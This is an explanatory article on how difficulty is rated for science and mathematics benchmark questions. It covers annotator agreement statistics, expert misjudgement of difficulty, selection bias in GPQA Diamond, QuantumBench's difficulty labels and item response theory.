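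Counting the reasoning steps in a written solution would be a more objective measure of difficulty, but the count depends on the solution and on how finely its writer divides it. The Lloyd mirror question, for example, can be counted as one step or about five. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), a study of how models learn, uses the number of steps as one of several measures of how hard a question is for people, along with school grade.

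Scales based on education levels are more familiar, since most readers have some idea of what an undergraduate knows. The level of a course is a fair guide to the concepts a question involves but a poor guide to its difficulty, because an undergraduate course can include both one-line exercises and problems that most of the class can't solve. People also interpret the labels differently, especially those for the highest levels.

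*Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering* (2023) asked lecturers at Delft University of Technology for three questions each: an easy one for a bachelor's student, one at master's level and an open research question. The study calls the open questions "Ph.D. level" because doctoral students spend their time on research rather than courses. In QuantumBench, a PhD-level question is one that only researchers can understand, but it still needs a known answer. Many people also describe GPQA as PhD-level, but some of its graduate coursework would be at master's level in the Delft study.

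Time has the advantage of real units. Four hours are twice as long as two, whereas nobody can say whether level 4 is twice as difficult as level 2. Time also combines everything that makes a problem hard, including the search for an idea, the calculation and the checking. This makes problems easy to compare but doesn't show why one takes so long. Time also depends heavily on the solver. The question about the twitching worm takes a specialist a few seconds but might take a physicist an afternoon in the library.

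Many published times are also estimates or targets. The three to five hours for a research task in FrontierScience are a target, and Wang and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks as a baseline, so nobody knows how close the real times are. The contributors to *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of 25 mathematics problems, drew on problems from their own research that had routinely taken them weeks. This is better evidence because the contributors did spend that time. But test-takers know that each problem has a neat answer, which a mathematician may not know during research, and that knowledge can save a lot of work.

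FrontierMath's difficulty is described by both education level and solving time. *Calabi-Yau at 50* places the benchmark's first three tiers at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest ones take several days. Problems could fit both the coursework level and the research-like solving times if they use concepts from courses in ways that no course would prepare a student for.

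### Background, creativity and execution

FrontierMath also collected more detailed ratings. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, problem authors estimated the background knowledge, creative insight and execution time that each of their problems required. This separates creativity from execution, which QuantumBench combines in one difficulty scale. QuantumBench would give a 4 both to a problem that needs a clever idea but little calculation and to a routine but enormous calculation, while FrontierMath would rate the first high on creativity and low on execution, and the second the reverse.

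The separation is useful only if the estimates are accurate, and creativity may be especially hard for an author to judge. People who invent a problem around a trick already know the trick, so it may seem more obvious to them than to others. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. If a correction changes what a solver has to do, the estimate made for the old version may no longer fit.

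Nobody can estimate the execution time for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows the solution. Epoch AI therefore rates the problems in its open-problem collection by how much a solution would matter. The lowest tier is for problems at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. A solution in the second tier would please a strong researcher in the area but probably attract little attention outside the subfield. In the third tier, a typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would take note, and in the top tier even mathematicians outside that area would want to know. These tiers are easier to judge than the difficulty of an unknown proof, but an important problem may turn out to have a short solution that everyone overlooked.

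Annotators can also compare questions instead of assigning each one a level. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a project on standardising difficulty ratings, showed people pairs of questions and asked which one an average high school graduate would be less likely to answer correctly. These comparisons rank the questions by difficulty but don't give any of them an absolute level. This method specifies the test-taker, which QuantumBench's difficulty scale does not, and annotators don't have to agree on what "tedious" means.

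Ranking QuantumBench's questions by difficulty through pairwise comparisons would be hard. Its 769 questions form 295,296 pairs, and even an efficient sorting method would need more than 6,000 comparisons. Many of these would be between a string theory question and one on optics or quantum chemistry, and few annotators know all three fields well enough to say which question is harder for a specialist.

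### Why averaging levels is questionable

Difficulty levels are ordinal, which means they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Averaging the levels treats the step from level 2 to level 3 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4, but nothing in the criteria makes them equal.

Which of two question sets is harder on average can depend on the numbers assigned to the difficulty levels, and numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 4 is only a convention. Suppose that typical questions at these levels take a physicist 1, 10, 30 and 180 minutes. One set has three questions at levels 2, 2 and 4, and another has three at level 3. The second set looks harder because its average level is higher (3 versus 2.67), but its questions take less time on average (30 minutes versus about 67).

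The median does not have this problem when the number of ratings is odd. The median question in the mixed set is at level 2 and takes 10 minutes, while the median question in the uniform set is at level 3 and takes 30. The order stays the same under any numbering that gives higher levels higher numbers. The median was therefore a sensible way for Minami and colleagues to combine three ratings, although it does not reflect how long the 180-minute question takes.

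After taking medians for individual questions, Minami and colleagues averaged the labels across the benchmark and got 2.68 for difficulty and 2.37 for expertise. They concluded that QuantumBench consists mainly of standard undergraduate questions. This is plausible given where the questions come from, but the averages are weak support for it. A difficulty of 2.68 could mean that 68% of the questions are at level 3 and the rest at level 2, or that 34% are at level 4 and the rest at level 2, which would be a very different test. The charts of how many questions are at each level are more informative.

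AInsteinBench also undoes the separation of science from engineering by averaging the two scores. Duston and colleagues call a task easy if the mean is at most 2.33, medium up to 3.66 and hard above that. These limits divide the range from 1 to 5 into three equal parts, which treats the levels as evenly spaced. With whole-number scores, 13 of the 25 possible combinations are medium, including research-level science with almost no programming and a great deal of programming with no science. The Qiskit repair, with scores of 5 and 2, would average 3.5 and also count as medium, although someone who didn't know the physics would have little chance of finding it.

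## How well do annotators agree?

Two careful annotators can reasonably differ by a level, as with the Lloyd mirror question. Occasional differences like that do little harm. But if they occurred on most questions, a question's label would depend largely on who rated it, and comparing a model's accuracy at levels 2 and 3 would reveal very little about difficulty. So the first thing to check about a set of ratings is rater agreement, which is how much more closely annotators' ratings of the same items match than they would by chance.

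Annotators can agree and still be wrong. If they all assume that long questions are hard, their ratings will agree closely even if test-takers find those questions easier because they include more explanation. Detecting a shared mistake requires comparing the ratings with test-takers' results. Education researchers have made this comparison with teachers' and examiners' ratings for decades, and most of their findings are discouraging.

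### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators put at the same level. Suppose that annotators A and B rate 100 questions and use only levels 2, 3 and 4:

| | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 | B chooses 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 2 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| A chooses 3 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| A chooses 4 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
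| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 30 + 25 + 15 = 70 questions, or 70%, but they would have agreed on some of these by chance. Each annotator puts 40% of the questions at level 2, so if both chose levels at random with the same frequencies, they would both choose level 2 for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the questions. They would also agree on 16% at level 3 and 4% at level 4, for a total of 36%.

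Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.53

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Here their agreement is slightly more than halfway between chance and perfect.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often the annotators use each category, as well as on the number of categories. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), teachers marked pupils' short answers as correct or incorrect and agreed 87% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75. If both teachers had accepted 80% of the answers, chance agreement would have been 68%, and 87% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.59.

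### Near misses and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa treats a 2 and a 4 as no worse a disagreement than a 2 and a 3. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty, often the square of the distance between the levels. Let *o*ᵢⱼ be the share of items that A puts at level *i* and B at level *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² the penalty. Then

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ)/(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ)

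A and B are one level apart on 30 questions and never two levels apart, so their average penalty is 0.30. By chance, they would be one level apart on 48% of the questions and two levels apart on 16%, for an average penalty of 0.48 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.12. The quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.30/1.12 ≈ 0.73.

If the penalty is the distance instead of its square, kappa is about 0.63. The same 100 pairs of ratings can produce a kappa of 0.53, 0.63 or 0.73, so a reader needs to know which version a paper used. The weights also treat the steps between levels as equal, which is the same assumption that makes averaging levels questionable.

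Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both rate every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, so it is a better fit for QuantumBench, which had three annotators who could skip questions. Alpha compares the disagreement between ratings of the same item with the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. An alpha of 1 means no disagreement, and 0 means as much disagreement as shuffling would produce. An item with only one rating doesn't count toward alpha, because there is no second rating to compare it with.

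### When most ratings are the same

High percent agreement is easy to achieve if nearly all the items belong at one level. Suppose that two annotators sort 100 questions into standard and hard:

| | B: standard | B: hard |
|---|---|---|
| A: standard | 85 | 5 |
| A: hard | 5 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 90% of the questions. But each labels 90% of them standard, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. This kappa is lower than in the first example, where they agreed on only 70% of the questions.

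Kappa is low even though the two annotators agree nine times out of ten, because they often disagree about which questions are hard. Of the 15 questions that at least one annotator called hard, only five were called hard by both. A test made up of the hard questions would therefore be rather different depending on which annotator's ratings were used.

Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful, because questions of about equal difficulty are hard to tell apart. This matters for QuantumBench because most of its difficulty labels are 2 or 3. The full table of paired ratings would be more informative than either percent agreement or kappa alone.

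### Training the annotators

Minami and colleagues report no agreement figure for their three annotators, so readers can't tell how well the meeting and the written guideline worked. Readers can't work out agreement from the final labels either, because a median doesn't show how far apart the ratings were. An alpha for each subject would have shown whether the labels are less reliable in some fields than in others. Even a high alpha would call for some caution, because the annotators discussed irregular cases during the work, so their ratings weren't fully independent.

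Other projects have tested their annotators first. For *SIQA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 17 people rate the quality of scientific images, such as molecular structures and geometric diagrams, on five-point scales. Each person first rated 30 test images and could continue only if their ratings had a rank correlation above 0.8 with a consensus of senior annotators. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same items. To limit fatigue, sessions lasted about an hour, followed by at least half an hour's rest.

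An entrance test like this removes people who misunderstood the scale, but it doesn't catch people who consistently rate too high. An annotator who rates every image exactly one level too high can still get a perfect rank correlation. The test also selects for agreement with the senior annotators, including on any mistakes they share.

Measuring agreement early can reveal that the instructions are the problem. In *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), two science education researchers drew on existing evaluation reports to score school science lessons from 0 to 3 on 13 criteria. They agreed 60.6% of the time on the first 29 lessons, but kappa was only 0.227 because they would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance.

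The coders then met twice with a senior researcher, went through their disagreements and wrote clearer decision rules. When they scored the same 29 lessons again, kappa rose to 0.724, though some of this increase may have come from remembering the discussions. During the main round, both coded a further check sample of 24 lessons and reached a kappa of 0.858, which is more convincing evidence of agreement.

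These two projects rated images and lessons, but experts can also agree on the difficulty of questions. In *Physics task development of prospective physics teachers using ChatGPT* (2023), two experienced raters had a kappa of 0.76 on whether a task's difficulty was right for a tenth-grade physics class, but only 0.35 on whether its wording was misleading. *Analysis of Learner Independent Variables for Estimating Assessment Items Difficulty Level* (2022) reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between experts who rated exam questions as low, moderate or high in difficulty. Both rating tasks were simpler than QuantumBench's, with only two or three categories, and the physics raters had a specific group of pupils in mind.

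### Agreeing without being right

*NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compares professors' estimates with exam results. Three professors at the University of Groningen estimated what percentage of students had answered each of 112 true-or-false questions correctly. The questions came from exams in neural networks and advanced machine learning. The professors were experts in both topics but had not taught these courses, and they could see the correct answers.

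Their estimates correlated moderately with one another, so they had similar ideas about which questions were hard. The students' results followed a different pattern. A rank correlation of 1 here would mean that a professor had put the questions in exactly the right order, and 0 that the order was no better than random:

| | Neural networks | Advanced machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
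| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three estimates | −0.02 | 0.17 |

Averaging the three professors' ratings didn't help. It cancels errors that differ between people, but not errors they all share. Professor 3 declined to rate 22 questions on unfamiliar concepts, and Zotos and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the better result on neural networks. If so, letting the QuantumBench annotators skip topics probably helped too.

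The professors rarely gave an estimate below 50%, but on some questions fewer than 40% of the students answered correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. These were probably trick questions, which are hard to recognize when you already know the answer.

More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar worked with four professional test developers with 3 to 20 years of experience. Over seven three-hour sessions, they estimated the difficulty of questions about written English, discussed the questions, and compared their estimates with data from about 2,000 students. They then rated 100 new questions, again discussing each one first.

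After training, the developers' interrater reliability, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 on one set of 50 questions and 0.91 on the other. Despite this agreement, their ratings were not accurate enough to replace trials with students, and they couldn't explain why some questions were harder than others that tested the same grammatical error. The developers had a table of average difficulties for each type of error, which would have made their ratings more similar. Bejar points out that discussion can also raise agreement by leading raters to make the same mistakes. This is a reason to measure agreement both before and after annotators discuss the items.

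### Setting a pass mark

Many professional exams use experts' estimates of difficulty to set the pass mark. In the Angoff method, each judge imagines candidates who are only just good enough to pass and estimates what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. Adding up each judge's estimates and averaging the totals gives the pass mark. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes a version in which judges make their first estimates at home and can revise them after a meeting.

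In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The estimates were not very accurate for the class as a whole and even less accurate for borderline students, the group that matters for the Angoff method.

*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* found that eight judges had an average error of 0.14 across two 90-question tests, so if a borderline student has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a typical estimate would be around 46% or 74%. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) describes a correlation of 0.6 between estimated and actual difficulty as representative of published Angoff studies. Judges are better at ranking questions than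 at estimating percentages, and they tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate that of hard ones.

In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) show how much of the variation in such estimates comes from the judges. Ten lecturers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates each rated 120 questions from a basic science exam. Differences between the questions accounted for only 18% of the variation. Another 16% arose because some judges gave higher estimates overall than others, with averages ranging from 59% to 81%. The remaining 65% was mostly disagreement about which questions were harder, mixed with random error.

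More judges make the average more reliable. If *V*_q is the variance between questions and *V*_d the variance due to disagreement about individual questions, the reliability of the ranking from *n* judges is

*R* = *V*_q/(*V*_q + *V*_d/*n*)

Kassab and colleagues found *V*_q = 58.9 and *V*_d = 209.5, which gives a reliability of 0.22 for one judge, 0.46 for three and 0.74 for all ten. QuantumBench has at most three ratings per question. Its annotators had a different task and may have agreed more closely, but we can't tell without an agreement figure.

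The ten judges' average estimates correlated at 0.44 with the share of students who answered each question correctly. Dividing this correlation by the square root of the reliability gives roughly 0.51 for an unlimited number of similar judges. Three judges would be expected to reach about 0.34. Adding judges would thus help a small panel but leave most of the error. Part of that error may arise because the judges were thinking of borderline students, while the results came from all 73 who took the exam.

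Setting a pass mark requires less accurate ratings than labeling each question, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel over a whole exam. Even so, the simulation study *Insights into the Angoff method* recommends about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more questions.

Exam boards sometimes show judges how previous candidates performed. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, about a British exam for physicians, cites research suggesting that Angoff judgements are close to random without such data, but that judges who have the data may simply follow it. In that case, their estimates look accurate but add little information to the data.

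### What experts forget

Experts misjudge difficulty partly because they can't easily ignore what they know, a problem psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In four experiments reported in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. The participants' own knowledge consistently distorted their estimates.

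Karim, Maries and Singh (2018), in *Exploring one aspect of pedagogical content knowledge of teaching assistants*, asked first-year graduate students to predict what percentage of beginners would correctly answer each of 32 questions on electricity and magnetism after an introductory course. The average prediction was between 45% and 65% for all but five questions. The actual percentages ranged from 16% to 76% and averaged 41%. The graduate students underestimated the difficulty, especially of the hardest questions, and their predictions differed little between hard and easy questions.

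In one question, a positive charge is released from rest in a uniform electric field. The charge accelerates, but a quarter of the beginners thought it would stay where it was. Fewer than 10% of the graduate students expected this to be the most common mistake, and nearly all of those interviewed thought beginners would probably know that the charge moves.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake. Doyle, Maries and Singh (2026), in *Exploring pedagogical content knowledge of physics teaching assistants*, asked 70 graduate students to predict the most common wrong answers to questions about energy and momentum. The students often expected more naive mistakes than the beginners made. The topic may explain some of the difference. Everyone has intuitions about moving objects, so mistakes in mechanics are easier to imagine than mistakes about electric fields. If the direction of the error varies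 by topic, subtracting a fixed amount from experts' ratings won't correct it.

### Comparing questions instead

Experts rank questions better than they estimate percentages, so pairwise comparisons like those in Easy2Hard-Bench seem promising. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) tested such comparisons on six mathematics papers for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. More than 5,000 pupils had taken each paper. The correlation between the experts' ranking and the pupils' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.57.

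For comparison, Benton also tried to predict the questions' difficulty from the answers of a few randomly chosen pupils. One pupil's answers were about as informative as the whole panel's comparisons, and five pupils' answers were almost certain to be more informative.

Some earlier studies had much higher correlations. One from 1952 had a correlation of 0.84 for arithmetic questions, and a later one on a college admissions test had about 0.8. But correlations also depend on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If you add a few single-digit sums to a difficult exam, any expert will identify them as the easiest, and the correlation will rise even though the expert is no better at judging the rest. The admissions study had a typical prediction error of 19 percentage points, while a study with a correlation of only 0.18 had a smaller error, 17 points, because its questions differed less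 in difficulty.

Annotators of science questions will likewise look more accurate on a collection that runs from school exercises to research problems than on QuantumBench, where most questions are at two neighbouring levels. A low correlation on QuantumBench would therefore not prove that its annotators were worse.

Benton suggests it might be better to replace the experts with the same number of students and have the students answer the questions. The main obstacle is that answering questions takes much longer than rating them. The Groningen professors took an average of 2 hours and 15 minutes to make 112 estimates, or about 1.2 minutes each. At that speed, one person could rate all 769 QuantumBench questions in about 15 hours, while answering them at ten minutes each would take 128 hours.

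## Do the ratings predict who answers correctly?

GPQA tested its questions on people. Experts got 65% right, and skilled outsiders got 34%. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that the experts' score rises to 74% after discounting errors the experts later identified.

These scores include lucky guesses. If everyone either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%. The outsiders did only a little better than guessing, even with half an hour per question and a search engine.

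### The same questions, different people

An annotator who rates how much expertise a question requires is predicting how people with less training would do on it. GPQA measured this by having such people answer the questions. The 31-point gap between their accuracy and the experts' is therefore more direct evidence that the questions require expertise than any rating could be.

Flawed questions can't explain the gap between the experts' and outsiders' scores, since both groups answered the same questions. A wrong answer key would shrink the gap, because the experts are more likely to give the true answer and lose the point. Lack of effort by the outsiders is also an unlikely explanation, given how long they spent on each question.

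But the gap is an average over the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show which questions need expertise. A handful of answers per question is too few to find out. If an expert and an outsider both guess on a question, there is a 19% chance that the expert is right and the outsider wrong, which looks just like an effect of expertise. It is also hard to tell from the gap why the outsiders failed. The same gap would appear whether they lacked a fact or faced a long derivation that only a specialist could start.

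### Why Diamond needs its own human baseline

The Diamond subset includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, so their accuracy on it is 100% by construction, even if they got some right by luck.

Suppose that half of the questions in the original pool are ones that an expert gets right 90% of the time, and the other half are ones that an expert gets right 40% of the time. The average is 65%, as on GPQA. Two experts both succeed on 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones, so the easier questions make up about 84% of those that survive. A new expert would then score

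0.835 × 0.9 + 0.165 × 0.4 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. The experts who took part in the selection would seem 18 points better than that, and the 65% from the full pool would be 17 points too low. Neither number is a fair human baseline for Diamond.

Selection also distorts the outsiders' score, but downward. Suppose outsiders guess on every question, and a question is kept only if at most one of three gets it right. Those three will average about 17% on the questions that are kept, because the questions on which two or three of them guessed correctly were removed. Three new outsiders who also guessed would average 25%. A human baseline for Diamond needs people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. OpenAI recruited such a group, experts with PhDs, for the release of o1 in 2024 and reported a score of about 70%, which is a fairer figure to compare with a model's Diamond score.

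QuantumBench and FrontierScience have no human baseline of any kind, so the only results available for testing their ratings are those of models.

### Experts who rate what they have just answered

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has expert ratings, expert answers and model answers for the same questions. It asks for predictions of 405 experimental results in physics, chemistry and biology. The results came from papers published after March 2025, to make it unlikely that the models had seen them in training. A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and got about 20% right. The models got between 14% and 26%.

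The experts also rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for feasibility, meaning how predictable the result was without doing the experiment. They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated lowest for feasibility and about 80% of those they rated highest. Their accuracy also fell as their difficulty ratings rose.

These experts did much better than the Groningen professors, whose estimates barely tracked their students' results. But the experts had the advantage of having just tried to answer the questions they rated, and people who know they are guessing will naturally call a question hard. The questions also ranged from nearly unpredictable to fairly obvious, and a wide range makes any rater look more accurate.

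The models' results are a tougher test of the ratings, because an expert's awareness of guessing can't affect whether a model answers correctly. The models also did better on questions that the experts had rated as easier or more feasible. On this benchmark, then, experts could identify many of the questions that both people and models had trouble with.

### Accuracy by level on QuantumBench

QuantumBench's annotators rated how difficult each question would be for other people to answer and how much expertise it would require. Minami and colleagues tested 48 model configurations, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and compared accuracy at each level. Accuracy fell moderately as either rating rose, but the differences between difficulty levels 2 and 3 and between expertise levels 1 and 2 were not statistically significant.

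Most of the questions are rated 2 or 3 for difficulty, so for most of the benchmark the rating is of little use in predicting whether a model will answer correctly. The two levels may still differ. Suppose each has 300 questions and a model gets about 75% of them right. Chance alone would often produce a gap of several percentage points between the levels, and the gap would have to be about seven points to reach the usual threshold for significance. Testing more models helps less than one might expect, because they all answer the same questions and often make the same mistakes.

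Unreliable labels would also make any difference between the levels look smaller. If a quarter of the questions at each level really belonged at the other, a true gap of ten points would shrink to five. Without a figure for rater agreement, there is no way to tell how large this effect was.

Minami and colleagues think something other than difficulty or expertise causes many of the errors at the middle levels. Models skipped necessary steps, relied on common sense instead of the definitions in the question, mixed up signs and indices, or calculated the wrong quantity. These mistakes can happen on easy questions as well as hard ones.

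Optics questions caused a different problem, because many of them describe in words where the lenses are and which way the light travels. A physicist would sketch the arrangement, but a model has to work it out from the text, and the older and non-reasoning models did poorly on these questions. An annotator who judges only the physics wouldn't count working out the arrangement as a source of difficulty.

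### The commuting-observables question

The most striking mismatch between difficulty rating and model accuracy in the QuantumBench paper is a question about angular momentum. The annotators rated its difficulty 2, meaning that the solution is obvious and the calculations are simple, but the models answered it correctly only 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The question is whether *L*_xy and *L*_z form a complete set of commuting observables, where *L*_xy = *L*_x² + *L*_y². Observables are measurable quantities, and these two are built from the components of angular momentum along three axes. Two observables commute if a particle can have definite values of both at once, and the set is complete if those values are enough to identify the particle's state.

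The total angular momentum satisfies *L*² = *L*_x² + *L*_y² + *L*_z², so *L*_xy is just *L*² − *L*_z². Every physics student learns that *L*² and *L*_z commute, which means that *L*_xy and *L*_z do too. Two numbers, *j* and *m*, label the states, and the observables have the values

*L*_xy = ħ²[*j*(*j* + 1) − *m*²] and *L*_z = ħ*m*

where ħ is a constant. The value of *L*_z gives *m*. Adding *m*² back to the first expression then gives *j*(*j* + 1), and therefore *j*. Together the two values identify the state, so the answer is yes.

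OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly found that the observables commute but wrongly concluded that the set was incomplete. It checked only *L*_xy, which equals 2ħ² both for *j* = 1, *m* = 0 and for *j* = 2, *m* = ±2. But *L*_z is 0 in the first case and ±2ħ in the others, so the two observables together distinguish these states.

A physicist who spots that *L*_xy is *L*² − *L*_z² can finish in a line or two, which fits a rating of 2. But the annotators may have found the question easy because they already knew the trick. Many students might make the same mistake as the model, but nobody has tested this.

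The question may also be ambiguous. A particle moving through space has a distance from the center as well as an angular momentum, and *L*_xy and *L*_z don't specify that distance. Someone who took the question to be about the particle's full state could reasonably answer no. The wording that Minami and colleagues quote allows this reading, though the answer options might rule it out.

One question is also too little evidence to reject a set of labels. Among hundreds of questions rated 2 or 3, a few surprising results are inevitable, and Minami and colleagues chose this question to illustrate how models fail. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5, so current models may well answer it correctly.

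### Levels that work on average but not on every topic

Quiz questions allow a larger test, because quiz writers routinely label them by level. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models on TriviaRoomQA-French, a set of 8,640 four-option questions on 288 topics. Average accuracy was 0.60 on beginner questions, 0.52 on confirmed questions (the middle level) and 0.48 on expert questions. The labels therefore predict average model accuracy, although quiz writers had people in mind when they assigned them.

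Mosolova and Seddah then had five French speakers answer the same questions on the six topics where the models did best and the six where they did worst. The models were more accurate than the people on the first six topics and less accurate on the other six. On those harder topics, the people's accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, but the models stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing at every level.

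Even an easy question is hard for a model that has no information about the topic. For example, only four of the 30 models correctly answered what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Many people would find the pin question easier because they have seen the film, but encyclopedias probably cover the sphere more thoroughly.

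The line for the hard topics is flat partly because of how Mosolova and Seddah chose them. Accuracy on four-option questions can't fall far below 25% except by chance, so a topic with an average near 25% must have similar accuracy at all three levels. A group of people would show the same pattern on topics chosen because the group knew nothing about them. The human curve is also uncertain because there were only five participants. The safer conclusion is that a model's knowledge of the topic can matter more than the question's level.

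In other benchmarks, the labels predicted accuracy less well. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, labeled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models. The paper treats this as a problem with the labels, which is plausible, but only 64 questions were hard, so a model's accuracy on them can easily be off by five or six points by chance.

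On *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and vocabulary, the median accuracy of models was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. On syntax questions, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but some models scored higher on hard questions about word formation than on medium ones.

### Item response theory

If weak models answer half of one set of questions correctly and strong models answer half of another, the second set is harder despite the equal accuracy. Item response theory accounts for this by using the record of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

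In the simplest version, each test-taker has one number for ability, θ, and each question has one number for difficulty, *b*. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, so a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance.

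For multiple-choice tests, *Easy2Hard-Bench* adds a guessing term *c*, the chance of success for someone with no ability at all:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

With eight options, *c* is 0.125 if the guesses are random. The 73% then becomes 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.731 ≈ 0.7646, or about 76%.

| Ability minus difficulty | No guessing | Eight options |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 23% |
| −1 | 27% | 36% |
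| 0 | 50% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% |

A computer then calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change anyone's chance of answering a question correctly. A difficulty of 1.5 from one analysis therefore can't be compared with a 1.5 from another unless the two analyses share some questions or test-takers.

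Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this method to raw failure rates because it accounts for the capability of the models that fail each question. The advantage is greatest when different models have answered different questions. If every model has answered every question and there is no guessing term, the simple formula puts the questions in the same order as their failure rates, but it also places them on a scale where the distances between them are meaningful.

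The method also needs test-takers of varied ability. If every model fails a question, we can tell that it is too hard for them but not by how much. Sun and colleagues therefore chose models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters for most of the benchmarks they analyzed. Using only the current leading models would work poorly for GPQA Diamond, because they answer nearly all its questions correctly.

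The formula assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and that a stronger test-taker has a better chance than a weaker one on every question. The quiz results violate these assumptions when the analysis includes both people and models, because the models did better on some topics and the people did better on others.

### Checking the estimates against people

*Easy2Hard-Bench* used the answers of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of questions in three existing collections. To check the estimates, 50 people compared the difficulty of paired questions, with 100 pairs from each collection and five people judging each pair. The estimates agreed with the majority on 94% of the pairs of arithmetic word problems, 74% of the school science pairs and 73% of the commonsense pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

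The result for arithmetic is impressive. People can roughly count the steps in a word problem, but many participants said they struggled to rank the science and commonsense questions. Some of the disagreement on those pairs may therefore come from the participants' judgments rather than the estimates.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that *Easy2Hard-Bench* searched for a subset of models whose difficulty rankings best matched human judgments, according to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). That search makes good agreement with people less surprising, especially if the same judgments were used for the search and the check. The participants also only compared the questions, so they may have agreed with the models' results and still been wrong about which questions people would get right.

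Kordi and colleagues repeated the exercise without choosing models to match people. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six collections from the results of more than 4,000 models on each, then sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. The estimates carried over to models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used to make them and which did steadily worse from the easiest group to the hardest.

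The estimates were much less closely related to the usual human measures of difficulty. On the school science questions, they correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard. Longer answers tended to go with harder questions in one collection of competition mathematics (rank correlation 0.56), but with slightly easier ones in an extended version of GPQA (−0.17). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on arithmetic word problems and −0.08 on the competition problems.

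### Wrong ratings or different difficulties?

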